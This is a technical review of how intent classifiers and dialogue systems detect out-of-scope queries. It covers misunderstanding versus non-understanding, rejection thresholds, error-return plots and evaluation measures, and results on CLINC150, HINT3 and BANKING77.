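The 20.0 is an average of five runs with an error of plus or minus 20, which is what one complete failure and four perfect runs would produce. So the squared features remove a real weakness of the ordinary "none" class. In the normal pixel range, however, the two kinds of "none" class perform about equally, and most of their advantage there presumably comes from the auxiliary training images. The density model, which estimates how common an encoding is among known inputs, is perfect on the scaled noise and much worse on the other inputs.

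### What carries over to text

Hein and colleagues note that their theorem about scaling up inputs does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a limited range. Text is more restricted still. A model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum input length, so it has a finite number of possible inputs, and for fixed weights its highest possible confidence is below 1 (rounding aside). Users also can't scale up a sentence by repeating a word, because the repetition creates a new input rather than a multiple of the old one.

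Transformers, the type of network behind BERT and RoBERTa, aren't piecewise affine either, because they multiply features by one another and their usual activation functions are curved. They also apply layer normalisation, which subtracts a vector's mean from each of its numbers, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and offset. Doubling the vector beforehand leaves the result practically unchanged. Rashid and colleagues point out that everything computed after this step, including the scores, stays bounded, so the far-away effect disappears.

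*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that if an infinitely wide network has a single layer normalisation anywhere in it, its expected output stays bounded however far the input is from the training data. Without one, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. The proof assumes training to convergence on squared error, whereas intent classifiers normally use cross-entropy. The paper also shows that the guarantee depends on the training process, because some weights that minimise the training loss can give arbitrarily large outputs even with layer normalisation.

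A bound on the scores isn't necessarily a low one. Apart from the biases, the lead of intent k over intent j is at most

‖w_k − w_j‖ · ‖h‖

Before the learned scale and offset, a normalised vector of 768 numbers has a length of √768, or about 27.7. If the difference between two intents' weight vectors, w_k − w_j, has a length of 0.5 (an invented figure), intent k's score can lead intent j's by as much as 13.9. A lead of 10 over each of 149 other intents would already give a confidence of 0.993. Cross-entropy training tends to lengthen the weight vectors, which raises the maximum lead.

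The squared-feature class works because its score can outgrow the others, and layer normalisation also prevents this. The squares of those 768 numbers always add up to 768, so with equal weights the extra class would get the same score for every query. With unequal weights its score could vary, but still not outgrow the others. Rashid and colleagues tested their method only on images and left language models to future work.

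Neither the confidence limit of 1 nor the prediction that confidence rises with distance applies to text. But training on known intents still doesn't require a model to have low confidence on other queries.

### Near queries

In Zheng and colleagues' Bixby tests, with plain confidence as the score, the queries least like the supported ones were easier to catch than those that resembled them. This suggests that distance from the supported queries is not the main cause of confident errors in dialogue systems, because if it were, the least similar queries should have been the hardest to catch.

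For near queries, a simpler explanation is that they end up close to supported queries in the encoding. Suppose training has given a supported query with encoding h a lead of 8 over each rival intent, and an unsupported query has encoding h′. Then its lead over each rival is at least

8 − ‖w_k − w_j‖ · ‖h′ − h‖

If the weight differences have length 0.5 and the two encodings are a distance of 4 apart, the unsupported query still has a lead of at least 6. With three intents, that means a confidence of at least 0.995. "Turn on the Bluetooth please" could therefore get almost the same confidence as a request to turn on the wifi, without any extrapolation. The cause here is the large lead that training produced for a nearby supported query, whereas the theorem concerns inputs far from the data, where nothing in training constrains the scores.

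Training a network to be less confident on noise may do little to lower its confidence on unfamiliar inputs that resemble its training data. Hein and colleagues retrained their CIFAR-10 network to give low confidence on noise images. Its average confidence on noise fell from 0.825 to 0.100, the lowest possible with ten classes. Its average confidence on CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other kinds of objects, stayed at 0.764.

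Zhang and colleagues found a similar weakness in text. Pre-trained transformers did poorly on out-of-scope queries from the system's own domain, especially when the intents were fine-grained and there were few training examples. To find out why, they examined the confidence scores and the keywords that these queries shared with supported intents. Shared keywords are the more likely cause in such cases, although two queries can also have similar encodings without sharing any words.

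## Misunderstanding and non-understanding

Some out-of-scope queries get confidence scores as high as those of supported queries, so a low rejection threshold lets misunderstandings through, while a high one turns requests the system could have served into non-understandings. The distinction between these two failures comes from work on conversation between people.

### Ferns and television aerials

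*Repairing conversational misunderstandings and non-understandings* (Hirst, McRoy et al., 1994) describes computer models of how two speakers resolve such problems. By its definitions, a listener who does not understand finds either no complete interpretation or several with no way to choose between them, and knows that something is wrong. A listener who misunderstands settles on an interpretation that seems complete and correct but isn't what the speaker meant, and at first doesn't notice.

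They quote a recorded conversation that seems to contain both, though they use it to show how people agree on what a phrase refers to. One speaker asks what "that weird creature over there" is. The other isn't sure which object this means and asks whether it's the one in the corner. The first speaker says yes, and the second explains that it's just a fern. This is a misunderstanding, and they discover it only when the first speaker objects that the creature is to the left of the fern. The creature turns out to be a television aerial.

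Here the speaker noticed the listener's mistake. Listeners can also notice their own mistakes, when the next remark makes sense only if an earlier one meant something else. If neither person notices, they may continue to misunderstand each other.

Hirst and colleagues distinguish misconceptions from both misunderstanding and non-understanding, because a misconception is an error in what someone already believed. A user who asks a phone without Bluetooth to turn Bluetooth on has a misconception about the phone. If the phone turns on its wifi instead, it has misunderstood the request.

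### When not understanding is a decision

Skantze (2003), in *Exploring Human Error Handling Strategies*, applied the distinction to spoken dialogue systems and pointed out that how a system handles a noisy result partly determines which of the two occurs. It can interpret the result and risk a misunderstanding, or treat the input as not understood.

To see how people make this decision, he put a speech recogniser between pairs of them. Eight users had to find their way around a simulated campus, and each got directions from one of eight operators. The operators couldn't hear the users but read the recogniser's output on a screen, with less certain words in a lighter grey. The word error rate was about 42 percent, yet the operators misunderstood very few utterances, because they were good at telling which results, or which parts of them, to disregard. The users said afterwards that they had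 almost always felt understood, despite many non-understandings. The operators often hid these by asking a question about the task instead of admitting they hadn't understood.

An automatic system has to make the same decision with less information, since the operators had a map and knew what the conversation was about. But the experiment suggests that a high error rate in the input needn't cause many misunderstandings.

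*Miscommunication and error handling*, a chapter of Skantze's later thesis, widened the definition of non-understanding to include cases where the listener is not confident enough to choose an interpretation. The wider definition is the one that fits a model that rejects queries when its confidence falls below a threshold.

Bohus and Rudnicky define a non-understanding more narrowly, as a failure to obtain any interpretation. They also count rejections as non-understandings, because these leave the dialogue manager without an interpretation. Bohus (2007), in *Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces*, notes that an earlier definition by McRoy and Hirst also covers incomplete and ambiguous interpretations. If an intent classifier gives two intents a confidence of about 0.45 each, a person equally unsure between them would have a non-understanding under Hirst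 and colleagues' definition. A forced-choice classifier picks whichever intent scores slightly higher, and if that intent is wrong, the result is a misunderstanding.

Bohus divides non-understandings into three kinds, with examples from RoomLine, the room-booking line:

- **No input.** The caller said "two", the recogniser heard "do you", and the parser found nothing in it that the grammar covered.
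- **Unexpected input.** The system asked whether the caller wanted a small room or a large one. The caller said "large" and the recogniser heard "March", which the parser understood as a month, but a month didn't answer the question.
- **Rejection.** The system had an interpretation that fitted the conversation but declined to use it because the confidence score was too low.

A trained intent classifier has no equivalent of the first kind, since it returns an intent even for "do you". Some dialogue managers may still catch an intent that makes no sense at that point in the conversation. Otherwise, non-understandings come only from rejection, so a system without a rejection threshold has none.

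### What the system can know

Bohus and Rudnicky say that a system, by definition, detects every non-understanding. Either the parser has returned nothing or the score is below the threshold, and the software can check this without information about what the user meant. A misunderstanding is a mismatch between the system's interpretation and the user's intention. The system has access only to the interpretation, so it needs other evidence to detect the mismatch.

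Before the system acts, the main evidence of a misunderstanding is the confidence score. Bohus remarks that perfect confidence scores would prevent misunderstandings. After the system acts, the evidence is mostly what the user says next, which may come late. In one of his examples, a caller asks for a room next Thursday, and RoomLine recognizes the day as "Tuesday" with a confidence of 0.68. It asks what time the caller needs the room, and the caller answers. The caller can't tell that anything is wrong until RoomLine offers rooms for "Tuesday, June 27th". In another example, RoomLine recognizes "guest user" as "next Tuesday" but immediately repeats the date, so the caller can notice the error.

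Even then, the caller may not object. Bohus found that when a system asked users to confirm what it had recognized, they often left mistakes uncorrected unless the correction mattered for their task. The system must also be able to handle the objection. About half of RoomLine's unsupported requests were attempts to control the conversation in ways the system didn't support, such as "You got the wrong day!" and "Change the date!" So callers sometimes reported a misunderstanding with a request that was itself out of scope.

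With an intent classifier, the action itself may be the first sign of trouble, and by then a reservation may already be gone.

A system can detect that it has declined to act, but it usually cannot determine why the problem arose or whether its best interpretation was right. One RoomLine caller wanted to check that a room would hold forty people and had a network connection and a data projector. The recogniser garbled the sentence, but the parser still extracted all three details correctly. The system rejected this interpretation because its confidence score was only 0.14, and it had no information to distinguish this case from a justified rejection.

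### The possible outcomes

An input is either in scope or out of scope, and the system either accepts its best interpretation or rejects it. For an in-scope input, that interpretation may be right or wrong.

| | Accepted, correct intent | Accepted, wrong intent | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| In scope | Correct understanding | Misunderstanding | Non-understanding; a false rejection if the best intent was correct |
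| Out of scope | Impossible | Misunderstanding | Non-understanding, but the right decision |

*A Handsome Set of Metrics to Measure Utterance Classification Performance* (Suendermann, Liscombe and colleagues, 2009) contains a table much like this one for commercial telephone lines. In its examples, the system has asked the caller a yes-or-no question. Accepting "oh my god" as "no" is a false accept, while rejecting "I can't tell" is a true reject.

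Some of their terms are easy to misread. An "In-Grammar" utterance is one whose meaning belongs to a supported class, so they would count "erase reservation" as in-grammar, though Bohus and Rudnicky would not. "False Accept" covers only accepted out-of-grammar inputs, while an in-scope query accepted with the wrong intent is a "True Accept Wrong". "False Reject" covers every rejected in-scope query, including those the system would have got wrong.

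Correct rejections of out-of-scope queries are the biggest obstacle to comparing results. In Bohus and Rudnicky's terms they are non-understandings, so they add to a total that sounds like a count of failures. Suendermann and colleagues count them as successes in their overall score, True Total, which is the share of inputs that the system either accepts with the correct class or correctly rejects.

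*Miscommunication and error handling* distinguishes declining a proposal from failing to understand it. If one person suggests going to see a film and the other declines because he's already seen it, they have communicated successfully. On this view, a booking system that replies "I can't check the weather, I only book rooms" has understood the caller and declined the request. One that replies "Sorry, I didn't catch that" also doesn't act, but it hasn't shown any understanding. A confidence threshold alone supports only the second reply, because it detects that no known intent scored high enough but doesn't identify what the caller wanted.

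Even a correct rejection doesn't give the user what they asked for. Suendermann and colleagues had experts rate how well the system treated the caller in 446 calls to cable companies' service lines, then correlated these ratings with how often each outcome occurred. The correlation was 0.394 for correct acceptances and −0.155 for correct rejections. Presumably, calls with many unsupported requests or a lot of background noise go badly even when the system rejects all of these inputs. True Total had a correlation of 0.378, slightly lower than correct acceptances alone. This correlation rose to 0.972 when the researchers averaged the calls within each of the five rating levels, but averaging removes most of the variation between calls, and correct acceptances reached 0.969 by the same method.

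### A thousand queries

Suppose users send a system 1,000 queries, of which 900 are in scope and 100 are not. With forced choice, the classifier assigns a known intent to every query. If it gets 860 of the in-scope queries right, the other 40 and all 100 out-of-scope queries are misunderstandings, for a total of 140.

The developers now add a threshold. It rejects 70 of the out-of-scope queries, 16 of the in-scope queries that the classifier had misclassified, and 43 of those that the classifier had classified correctly.

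| | Accepted, correct intent | Accepted, wrong intent | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| In scope (900) | 817 | 24 | 59 |
| Out of scope (100) | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Total | 817 | 54 | 129 |

The threshold has prevented 86 misunderstandings at the price of 43 correct answers. Whether this counts as an improvement depends on the measure.

| Measure | Forced choice | With the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, as a share of all queries | 86.0% | 81.7% |
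| Correct answers, as a share of accepted queries | 86.0% | 93.8% |
| True Total | 86.0% | 88.7% |

The threshold has made the system worse by the first measure, which treats a misunderstanding and a rejection as equally bad and gives no credit for the 70 correct rejections. Artstein (2011), in *Error Return Plots*, found that the rules of QALD-1, a question-answering competition, used both measures, calling the first "recall" and the second "precision". He says that this penalised a refusal once and a wrong answer twice.

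The result also depends on how many queries are out of scope. If only 10 of the 1,000 queries were out of scope, and the classifier and threshold behaved as before, the threshold would prevent about 25 misunderstandings but lose about 47 correct answers. It would lower True Total from 94.6 to about 90.6 percent. A test set with too many out-of-scope queries can therefore make a threshold look better than it will be in use.

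### The RoomLine figures

The RoomLine study has figures for most of these outcomes. Bohus and Rudnicky recruited 46 people, mostly undergraduates and university staff, and gave each up to ten booking tasks to complete in 40 minutes. They presented the tasks as pictures so that participants wouldn't copy the wording of written instructions. In the control condition, the system responded to each non-understanding with one of ten recovery strategies chosen at random. In the other condition, a person listening to the call chose the strategy.

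The system failed to understand 17.0 percent of all 8,278 turns and misunderstood 13.5 percent. For non-native speakers of English, it failed to understand 25.2 percent of turns and misunderstood 22.5 percent, compared with 13.4 and 9.8 percent for native speakers.

In the control condition, which had 4,012 turns, 10.1 percent of turns were non-understandings before the system applied its rejection threshold. Rejection raised this to 17.2 percent. About 40 percent of the rejections were false, meaning that the system discarded a correct interpretation of what the caller said. These false rejections made up 2.9 percent of all turns and 17 percent of all non-understandings.

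The system rejected about 285 turns, about 170 of them correctly and 115 incorrectly, so it prevented about one and a half misunderstandings for each correct interpretation it discarded. Bohus and Rudnicky suggest improving the confidence scores and tuning the threshold to the task. In a companion paper, *A principled approach for rejection threshold optimization in spoken dialog systems* (2005), they estimate how harmful the errors are relative to each other and use those estimates to set a threshold for each state of the conversation.

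These rejections mostly guarded against mishearing. Bohus gives the sources of the errors that remained when he left rejections out.

| Source of the error | Non-understandings | Misunderstandings |
|---|---|---|
| Request for something the system can't do | 16.8% | 6.7% |
| Supported request in words outside the grammar | 15.3% | 6.1% |
| Speech recognition | 62.2% | 84.5% |
| Audio cut off in the wrong place | 5.7% | 2.7% |

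In the 2005 paper, speech recognition caused 62 percent of the non-understandings, which agrees with the table, but 77 percent of the misunderstandings, which does not. Both analyses use the control condition. In both, speech recognition caused most of the errors of each type, and unsupported requests caused a small minority of the misunderstandings.

Speech recognition errors also led to misunderstandings more often than the other sources did. When the recogniser misheard a supported request, a misunderstanding followed 71.6 percent of the time, probably because a misheard word tends to come out as another word the system knows, as when "Thursday" becomes "Tuesday". Unsupported requests led to a misunderstanding 42.4 percent of the time and a non-understanding the other 57.6 percent.

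A trained classifier without a threshold would turn all of these requests into misunderstandings, unless the dialogue manager detected the error. RoomLine avoided some of these misunderstandings because its parser found nothing to interpret.

The table is also a poor guide to typed chatbots, which have no speech recognition errors. Without those errors, unsupported requests and supported requests in unfamiliar words would each account for a much larger share of the total, even if users made them no more often. In RoomLine, the two kinds of request caused almost the same number of errors, with unsupported requests causing slightly more.

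### Plotting one error against the other

Raising the threshold reduces misunderstandings but increases non-understandings. In Bohus's account, moving it from 0 to 1 lowers the misunderstanding rate to zero and raises the non-understanding rate to 100 percent. A single threshold therefore describes only one of many possible systems, and Artstein proposed plotting them all in what he calls an error-return plot.

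The plot uses two rates:

error rate = wrong responses / all inputs

non-return rate = inputs with no response / all inputs

To plot the error rate against the non-return rate, a developer first makes the system respond to every input and ranks the responses by confidence. The developer then removes the responses one at a time, starting with the least confident, and after each removal plots the non-return rate on the horizontal axis and the error rate on the vertical axis. The curve starts at the forced-choice error rate and ends at zero, where the system responds to nothing. It never rises, because removing a wrong response lowers it with a slope of −1 and removing a correct one leaves it flat. A lower curve is better because it means fewer errors at the same non-return rate.

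With forced choice, the invented system has an error rate of 14.0 percent and a non-return rate of zero. With the threshold, the error rate falls to 5.4 percent and the non-return rate rises to 12.9 percent. The confidence scores are useful but far from perfect. Rejecting 129 queries at random would have reduced the error rate only to about 12.2 percent, while the same number of rejections would have reduced it to 1.1 percent if the scores had ranked every wrong response below every correct one.

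The non-return rate doesn't show which rejections were justified. Even a flawless detector would reject the 10 percent of these queries that are out of scope. Artstein therefore suggests a companion curve for the "missed chance rate", the proportion of inputs that the system would have answered correctly but didn't answer. The invented system's 43 false rejections give it a missed chance rate of 4.3 percent.

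The more familiar ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the proportion of correct responses that the system returns against the proportion of wrong responses that it returns. Its serious drawback here is that neither proportion shows how many responses were wrong to begin with. The invented system returns 817 of its 860 correct responses (95 percent) and 54 of its 140 wrong ones (39 percent). A much worse classifier that gets 500 of the 1,000 queries wrong could return the same proportions and so occupy the same point on the plot, but it would make about 193 misunderstandings instead of 54.

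Artstein gives an extreme case in which a system's errors are spread evenly through its confidence ranking, so its ROC curve is the same whether it gets 10 percent or 90 percent of inputs wrong. The area under a ROC curve, usually one comparing in-scope with out-of-scope queries, is a widely used detection score on which 50 is chance. It has a similar limitation, since it doesn't measure how often the classifier gets in-scope queries right or how many queries are out of scope.

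The ranking of two systems can also change along an error-return plot. Artstein shows this for a virtual soldier that answered potential recruits' questions about the US Army. Its classifier normally worked on whole words, and with forced choice it got over 30 percent of the test questions wrong. Versions that also used the sounds of the words made fewer errors when they had to answer nearly every question. But when the systems could decline 30 percent of the questions, the word-based version did better than most of the others. A developer who compared only forced-choice accuracy could therefore pick the wrong system.

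Which part of the curve matters depends on the application. For characters like this one, Artstein considers it usually acceptable to dodge about one question in five. He also warns that the plot is based on a fixed set of inputs, whereas in a real conversation the user's next remark depends partly on whether the system just misunderstood or declined to answer.

### Adding domains

One apparent solution to out-of-scope queries is to support more of them. Artstein tested how this affects the queries a system could already answer. He started with Ada and Grace, two virtual guides at the Museum of Science in Boston that answered visitors' questions about the exhibits and science. The original classifier got 10 percent of the test questions wrong when it had to answer every one. Its error rate fell to almost zero when it could decline 20 percent of them.

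He then added questions and answers from unrelated domains, which software had extracted from text, to the training data one domain at a time. The test questions still came only from the original domain. The expanded classifiers made more errors when forced to choose an answer, and declining more questions didn't easily reduce those errors. The added data had made the classifiers worse at both choosing answers and detecting wrong ones.

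Larson and Leach also found in their weather experiment that a classifier can assign an old intent's queries to a new intent, but their intents overlapped in meaning. The domains Artstein added caused confusion even though they were unrelated to the original one. He tested only one older system, so it's unclear how far this applies to newer classifiers, and the automatically extracted material may have been of poor quality. Training on 80 more classes made Dietterich and Guyer's image network better at detecting unfamiliar ones, but that is a different task from detecting wrong answers to familiar questions. Developers who add intents can check for the problem by rerunning the old test questions with and without the threshold.

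## How often classifiers accept out-of-scope queries

In published tests, classifiers accept anywhere from about 2 percent of out-of-scope queries to all of them. Some classifiers are better than others, but much of the spread comes from differences in who wrote the test queries, how similar those queries were to supported ones, and how the researchers set the threshold for rejecting a query.

### The measures

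The hypothetical system from the previous section received 900 in-scope and 100 out-of-scope queries. It assigned the correct intent to 817 of the in-scope queries and rejected 129 queries, 70 of which were out of scope.

| Measure | Definition | Invented system |
|---|---|---|
| In-scope accuracy | in-scope queries accepted with the correct intent / all in-scope queries | 817/900 = 90.8% |
| Out-of-scope recall | out-of-scope queries rejected / all out-of-scope queries | 70/100 = 70.0% |
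| Out-of-scope precision | out-of-scope queries rejected / all queries rejected | 70/129 = 54.3% |

The share of out-of-scope queries that the system accepts is 100 percent minus the recall, so 30 percent here. Precision also depends on the proportion of queries that are out of scope. If only 10 of the 1,000 queries were out of scope, recall would still be 70 percent, but precision would fall to about 10 percent, because the system would reject about 65 in-scope queries along with 7 out-of-scope ones.

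Two other measures don't depend on the threshold a developer chooses. AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a random in-scope query gets a higher confidence than a random out-of-scope one. Suppose three in-scope queries get 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and two out-of-scope queries get 0.7 and 0.3. The in-scope query has the higher confidence in 5 of the 6 pairs, so the AUROC is 83.3%.

FPR95 is the share of out-of-scope queries that a system accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95 percent of in-scope ones. For example, with 20 queries of each kind, the developer lowers the threshold until the system accepts 19 of the in-scope queries. If it also accepts 8 of the out-of-scope ones, FPR95 is 40 percent.

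That definition treats "in scope" as the positive class, so a false positive is an accepted out-of-scope query. Other papers treat "out of scope" as positive, so a false positive is a rejected in-scope query. In the same example, catching 19 of the 20 out-of-scope queries might mean rejecting 5 in-scope ones, and the same system's FPR95 would be 25 percent. AUROC is the same under both conventions, but the area under the precision-recall curve depends on which class is positive. In *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (2023), Qian, Qi and colleagues report this area both ways, and one of their detectors scores 72.1 with in-scope queries as the positive class and 87.0 with out-of-scope queries.

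Papers also report different measures for the same data. *AutoIntent* (2025), for instance, reports an F1 score of 61.1 percent on the out-of-scope class for the system it introduces. F1 combines precision and recall, so this score can't be compared directly with recall alone.

### CLINC150

The standard test is a dataset by Larson and colleagues, now usually called CLINC150. They asked crowd workers what they would say to an assistant on a given topic and sorted the answers into 150 intents by hand. In further tasks, workers rephrased queries or responded to described scenarios. Each intent has 100 training, 20 validation and 30 test queries.

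Some of the 1,200 out-of-scope queries were mistakes that workers had written for one of the intents but that fit none of them. The rest were responses to prompts on topics from Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere, with at most four queries from any one prompt. Only about 69 percent of all responses to these prompts were out of scope. Larson and colleagues put 100 out-of-scope queries in the training set, 100 in the validation set and 1,000 in the test set. They also kept all of a worker's in-scope queries in one set, so a model couldn't benefit from having already seen that worker's phrasing.

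They compared seven classifiers, ranging from a support vector machine (SVM) that uses only word counts to a fine-tuned BERT. Two of the seven came from development platforms, Rasa and Google's DialogFlow. In one arrangement, the classifier learned an extra out-of-scope intent from the 100 examples. In another, it treated a query as out of scope if its confidence fell below a threshold.

| Classifier | Extra intent: in-scope accuracy | Extra intent: out-of-scope recall | Threshold: in-scope accuracy | Threshold: out-of-scope recall |
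|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastText | 89.0 | 9.7 | 88.6 | 28.3 |
| SVM | 91.0 | 14.5 | 88.2 | 18.0 |
| Convolutional network | 91.2 | 18.9 | 90.9 | 30.9 |
| DialogFlow | 91.7 | 14.0 | 90.8 | 26.7 |
| Rasa | 91.5 | 45.3 | 90.9 | 31.2 |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 93.5 | 47.4 | 93.4 | 49.1 |
| BERT | 96.9 | 40.3 | 96.2 | 52.3 |

BERT, trained with an extra intent for out-of-scope queries, classified almost every in-scope query correctly but assigned 597 of the 1,000 out-of-scope queries to a known intent. In-scope accuracy is a poor predictor of this error, since DialogFlow and Rasa differ by 0.2 points on in-scope queries and by more than 30 on out-of-scope ones. When Larson and colleagues raised the number of out-of-scope training examples from 100 to 250, out-of-scope recall rose to 59.2 percent for BERT and to 66.0 percent for Rasa, the best result in the study.

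The threshold figures partly reflect how Larson and colleagues set the threshold. They took the value with the highest validation score over all intents, counting "out of scope" as one more intent. The validation set had 3,000 in-scope queries and 100 out-of-scope ones, so that score probably gave out-of-scope queries very little weight. The results were also erratic. Rasa's recall with a threshold fell from 31.2 to 1.0 percent when they halved the in-scope training data, and to zero when they gave some intents more training queries than others.

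They left out precision because they considered a rejected in-scope query less harmful than a completely wrong response. The omission matters little for BERT. Its in-scope accuracy was 96.2 percent, so the threshold rejected at most 171 of the 4,500 in-scope test queries, and precision was at least 75 percent.

All this describes the classifiers of 2019. In one run in *Agentic Clustering* (2026), a language model rejected 891 of the same 1,000 queries.

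### First messages to live chatbots

*HINT3* (Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2020) used the first messages that real users sent to three live chatbots over 15 days, rather than queries written to order by crowd workers. The chatbots belonged to a mattress retailer, a seller of fitness supplements and an online gaming company. Domain experts wrote the training queries but included no out-of-scope ones because the possibilities were endless.

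| Chatbot | Intents | Test queries | Out of scope | BERT's in-scope accuracy | Best in-scope accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mattresses | 21 | 397 | 166 (42%) | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| Supplements | 28 | 991 | 539 (54%) | 83.6 | 84.0 |
| Gaming | 59 | 983 | 708 (72%) | 58.5 | 66.5 |

These accuracies were measured at a threshold of only 0.1, so they are close to the best the systems could do on in-scope queries. BERT scored above 96% accuracy on CLINC150. Real users' spelling and slang probably account for some of the difference, but the chatbots also had much less training data. The gaming company's had about 8 queries per intent, compared with 100 in CLINC150.

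When correct rejections counted as correct answers, the best overall accuracy was in the low seventies for all three chatbots, but a gaming chatbot could score 72 percent by rejecting every message. Arora and colleagues therefore also report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for a chatbot that rejects everything and 1 for a perfect chatbot. The best systems scored between 0.4 and 0.6.

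In the mattress data, every system except Microsoft's LUIS gave high confidence to a significant share of out-of-scope queries, and LUIS avoided this only with lower accuracy on in-scope queries. The query "Covid19 how can you deliver" is typical. All four commercial and open platforms assigned it to the intent for checking whether the shop delivers to a given postcode, presumably because of the word "deliver".

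In HINT3, Arora and colleagues applied the out-of-scope label not only to unsupported requests but also to every message that mixed languages or used a non-Latin script, even if a supported intent covered what the user wanted. The annotators agreed on only 73 to 80 percent of messages, and some of the final labels are hard to reconcile. For example, "20 % discount available on emi" (a question about paying by instalments) is labelled as the offers intent, while a question about a 20 percent discount during lockdown is labelled out of scope.

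### Requests from inside a supported domain

To create near out-of-scope queries, Zhang and colleagues removed 5 of the 15 intents in CLINC150's banking domain, 5 of the 15 in its credit card domain, and 27 of the 77 in BANKING77, a dataset of customer questions to an online bank. For comparison, they also tested CLINC150's own out-of-scope queries, which they classed as far. They trained the classifiers without any out-of-scope examples and chose the threshold that maximized the sum of in-scope accuracy and out-of-scope recall. The results below are for RoBERTa, which generally did best, trained on five examples per intent.

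| System | Out-of-scope queries | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall | Out-of-scope precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, 10 intents | far | 83.8 | 97.0 | 92.9 |
| Banking, 10 intents | near | 83.8 | 78.4 | 78.6 |
| Credit cards, 10 intents | far | 81.2 | 96.7 | 91.4 |
| Credit cards, 10 intents | near | 64.5 | 86.8 | 63.3 |
| BANKING77, 50 intents | far | 62.1 | 93.9 | 68.7 |
| BANKING77, 50 intents | near | 43.0 | 83.1 | 46.3 |

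The two banking rows give the clearest comparison because their in-scope accuracy is the same. In those rows, the classifier accepted 3.0 percent of the far queries and 21.6 percent of the near ones. In the other two systems, recall fell by only about 10 points from far to near queries, but in-scope accuracy fell by 17 to 19 points, so the classifier caught near queries partly by rejecting more in-scope queries. This effect was severe with BERT on BANKING77, where recall on near queries was 90.9 percent but in-scope accuracy was 25.4 percent.

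The drop in banking precision from 92.9 to 78.6 is mostly an artefact of the number of queries tested. The test had 1,000 far queries but only 350 near ones, and by these figures the classifier rejected about 75 of the 500 in-scope queries in both cases. With 1,000 near queries, precision would have been about 91 percent.

BERT detected 93.4 percent of the far queries in the banking test, but 52.3 percent of the same queries when Larson and colleagues used a threshold in the 2019 study. A system with ten banking intents has fewer intents that an out-of-scope query can resemble than one with 150 intents in ten domains. Zhang and colleagues also chose a threshold that gave out-of-scope recall as much weight as in-scope accuracy, and BERT's in-scope accuracy was only 75.2 percent.

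Near queries are harder to detect because their confidence scores overlap with those of in-scope queries. RoBERTa's confidence on near queries rose when Zhang and colleagues used the full training data instead of five examples per intent. A classifier can't learn which similar requests are unsupported from more examples of supported ones. For example, it couldn't infer from examples of "how much is my bill?" that the bank has decided not to answer "when is my bill due?"

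Shared keywords seemed a probable cause of the errors, so Zhang and colleagues masked the five words that each confusing pair of intents shared most often. Most of the confusion remained. For example, the classifier still assigned a question about when to pay a water bill to the bill balance intent, with a confidence of 0.84, when little more than "what day" and "my water" was left. This suggests that shared keywords are not the whole explanation. However, masked sentences are unusual inputs, and a classifier may well be overconfident on them for other reasons.

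A benchmark made up mostly of far queries can hide all of this. Zhang and colleagues found that near queries made up 4 percent of the out-of-scope queries for banking in CLINC150. On a test set with that share, a classifier with the banking recalls in the table would score 96.3 percent overall, and one with the same recall on far queries that caught no near queries would score 93.1 percent. On traffic in which half of the out-of-scope queries were near, the two classifiers would score 87.7 and 48.5 percent.

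### A deployed platform

Qian, Qi and colleagues, most of them at IBM, work on a platform that more than 10,000 customers use to build chatbots. They compared plain confidence scores with their own detector, which lowers a query's score if no training example resembles it. Their test sets came from eight public collections, including CLINC150, BANKING77 and HINT3. They removed some intents so that each set contained out-of-scope queries similar to the in-scope ones.

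| Test sets | Detector | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all | Plain confidence | 85.9 | 65.2 | 44.5 |
| Average of all | Their detector | 86.4 | 79.3 | 27.2 |
| HINT3 only | Plain confidence | 75.1 | 43.7 | 73.7 |
| HINT3 only | Their detector | 69.4 | 54.9 | 71.0 |

On the messages from live chatbots, a system that accepts 95 percent of in-scope queries also accepts roughly seven in ten out-of-scope ones, even with the better detector. Averages over many public datasets look much better.

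Near queries are harder to catch for a classifier that has never seen any, but the study also found that training on examples of them can reverse this. Designers who use the platform can supply examples of requests that their chatbot should reject, and these tend to be near queries. Qian and colleagues trained an extra out-of-scope class on such examples. It caught 92.8 percent of new queries for the same unsupported intents but only 32.7 percent of far queries. Their own detector caught 80.8 and 71.4 percent, respectively. A classifier trained on a particular set of near queries may therefore miss most other out-of-scope queries.

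The paper compares accuracy only on public datasets, although its abstract says that the method outperforms standard ones in a real-world deployment. In the live test, Qian and colleagues ran the new detector on a random 10 percent of traffic for months and found that the top confidence score changed by less than 10 percent for more than 85 percent of queries. This shows that the update wouldn't disrupt customers' chatbots, whose designers had built rules around the old scores. Because the paper doesn't report correct labels for the live queries, readers can't tell from the test how many out-of-scope queries either version accepted.

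Businesses usually judge these chatbots by containment, the share of conversations that aren't transferred to a human agent for quality reasons. A user who gets a wrong answer and gives up could count as contained.

### Wrong labels

Some apparent classifier errors are labelling errors. *Agentic Clustering* gives examples from CLINC150. "Give me the weather forecast for today" is labelled out of scope, although the dataset has a weather intent. Eight out-of-scope queries are labelled with known intents. Five of them ask to change the name on a credit card account but are labelled as PIN changes, and three are about a lost school report card but are labelled as reports of a lost bank card. These are 9 of the 5,500 test queries, and nobody seems to have checked the rest systematically. This many errors wouldn't change the 2019 results, but they matter when systems differ by a fraction of a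 point.

BANKING77 has a larger problem with label errors. In *Label Errors in BANKING77*, Ying and Thomas (2022) used two automatic methods to find queries whose label didn't match a classifier's predictions and pairs of very similar queries with different labels. Together the methods flagged 1,428 of the 10,003 training queries, or 14 percent. Ying and Thomas hadn't yet checked these by hand, so the number of actual errors could be lower. Their classifier's accuracy rose from 88.2 to 92.4 percent without the flagged queries, but removing queries that are hard to classify would raise accuracy even if every label were right.

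Overlapping labels are a particular problem for near out-of-scope tests, which treat some of a dataset's intents as unsupported. Ying and Thomas give the example of two questions about how long a new card takes to arrive, one labelled *card_arrival* and the other *card_delivery_estimate*. Zhang and colleagues kept the first intent and removed the second, so their test requires a classifier to accept one way of asking the question and reject the other. Cases like this probably account for some of the poor results on BANKING77.

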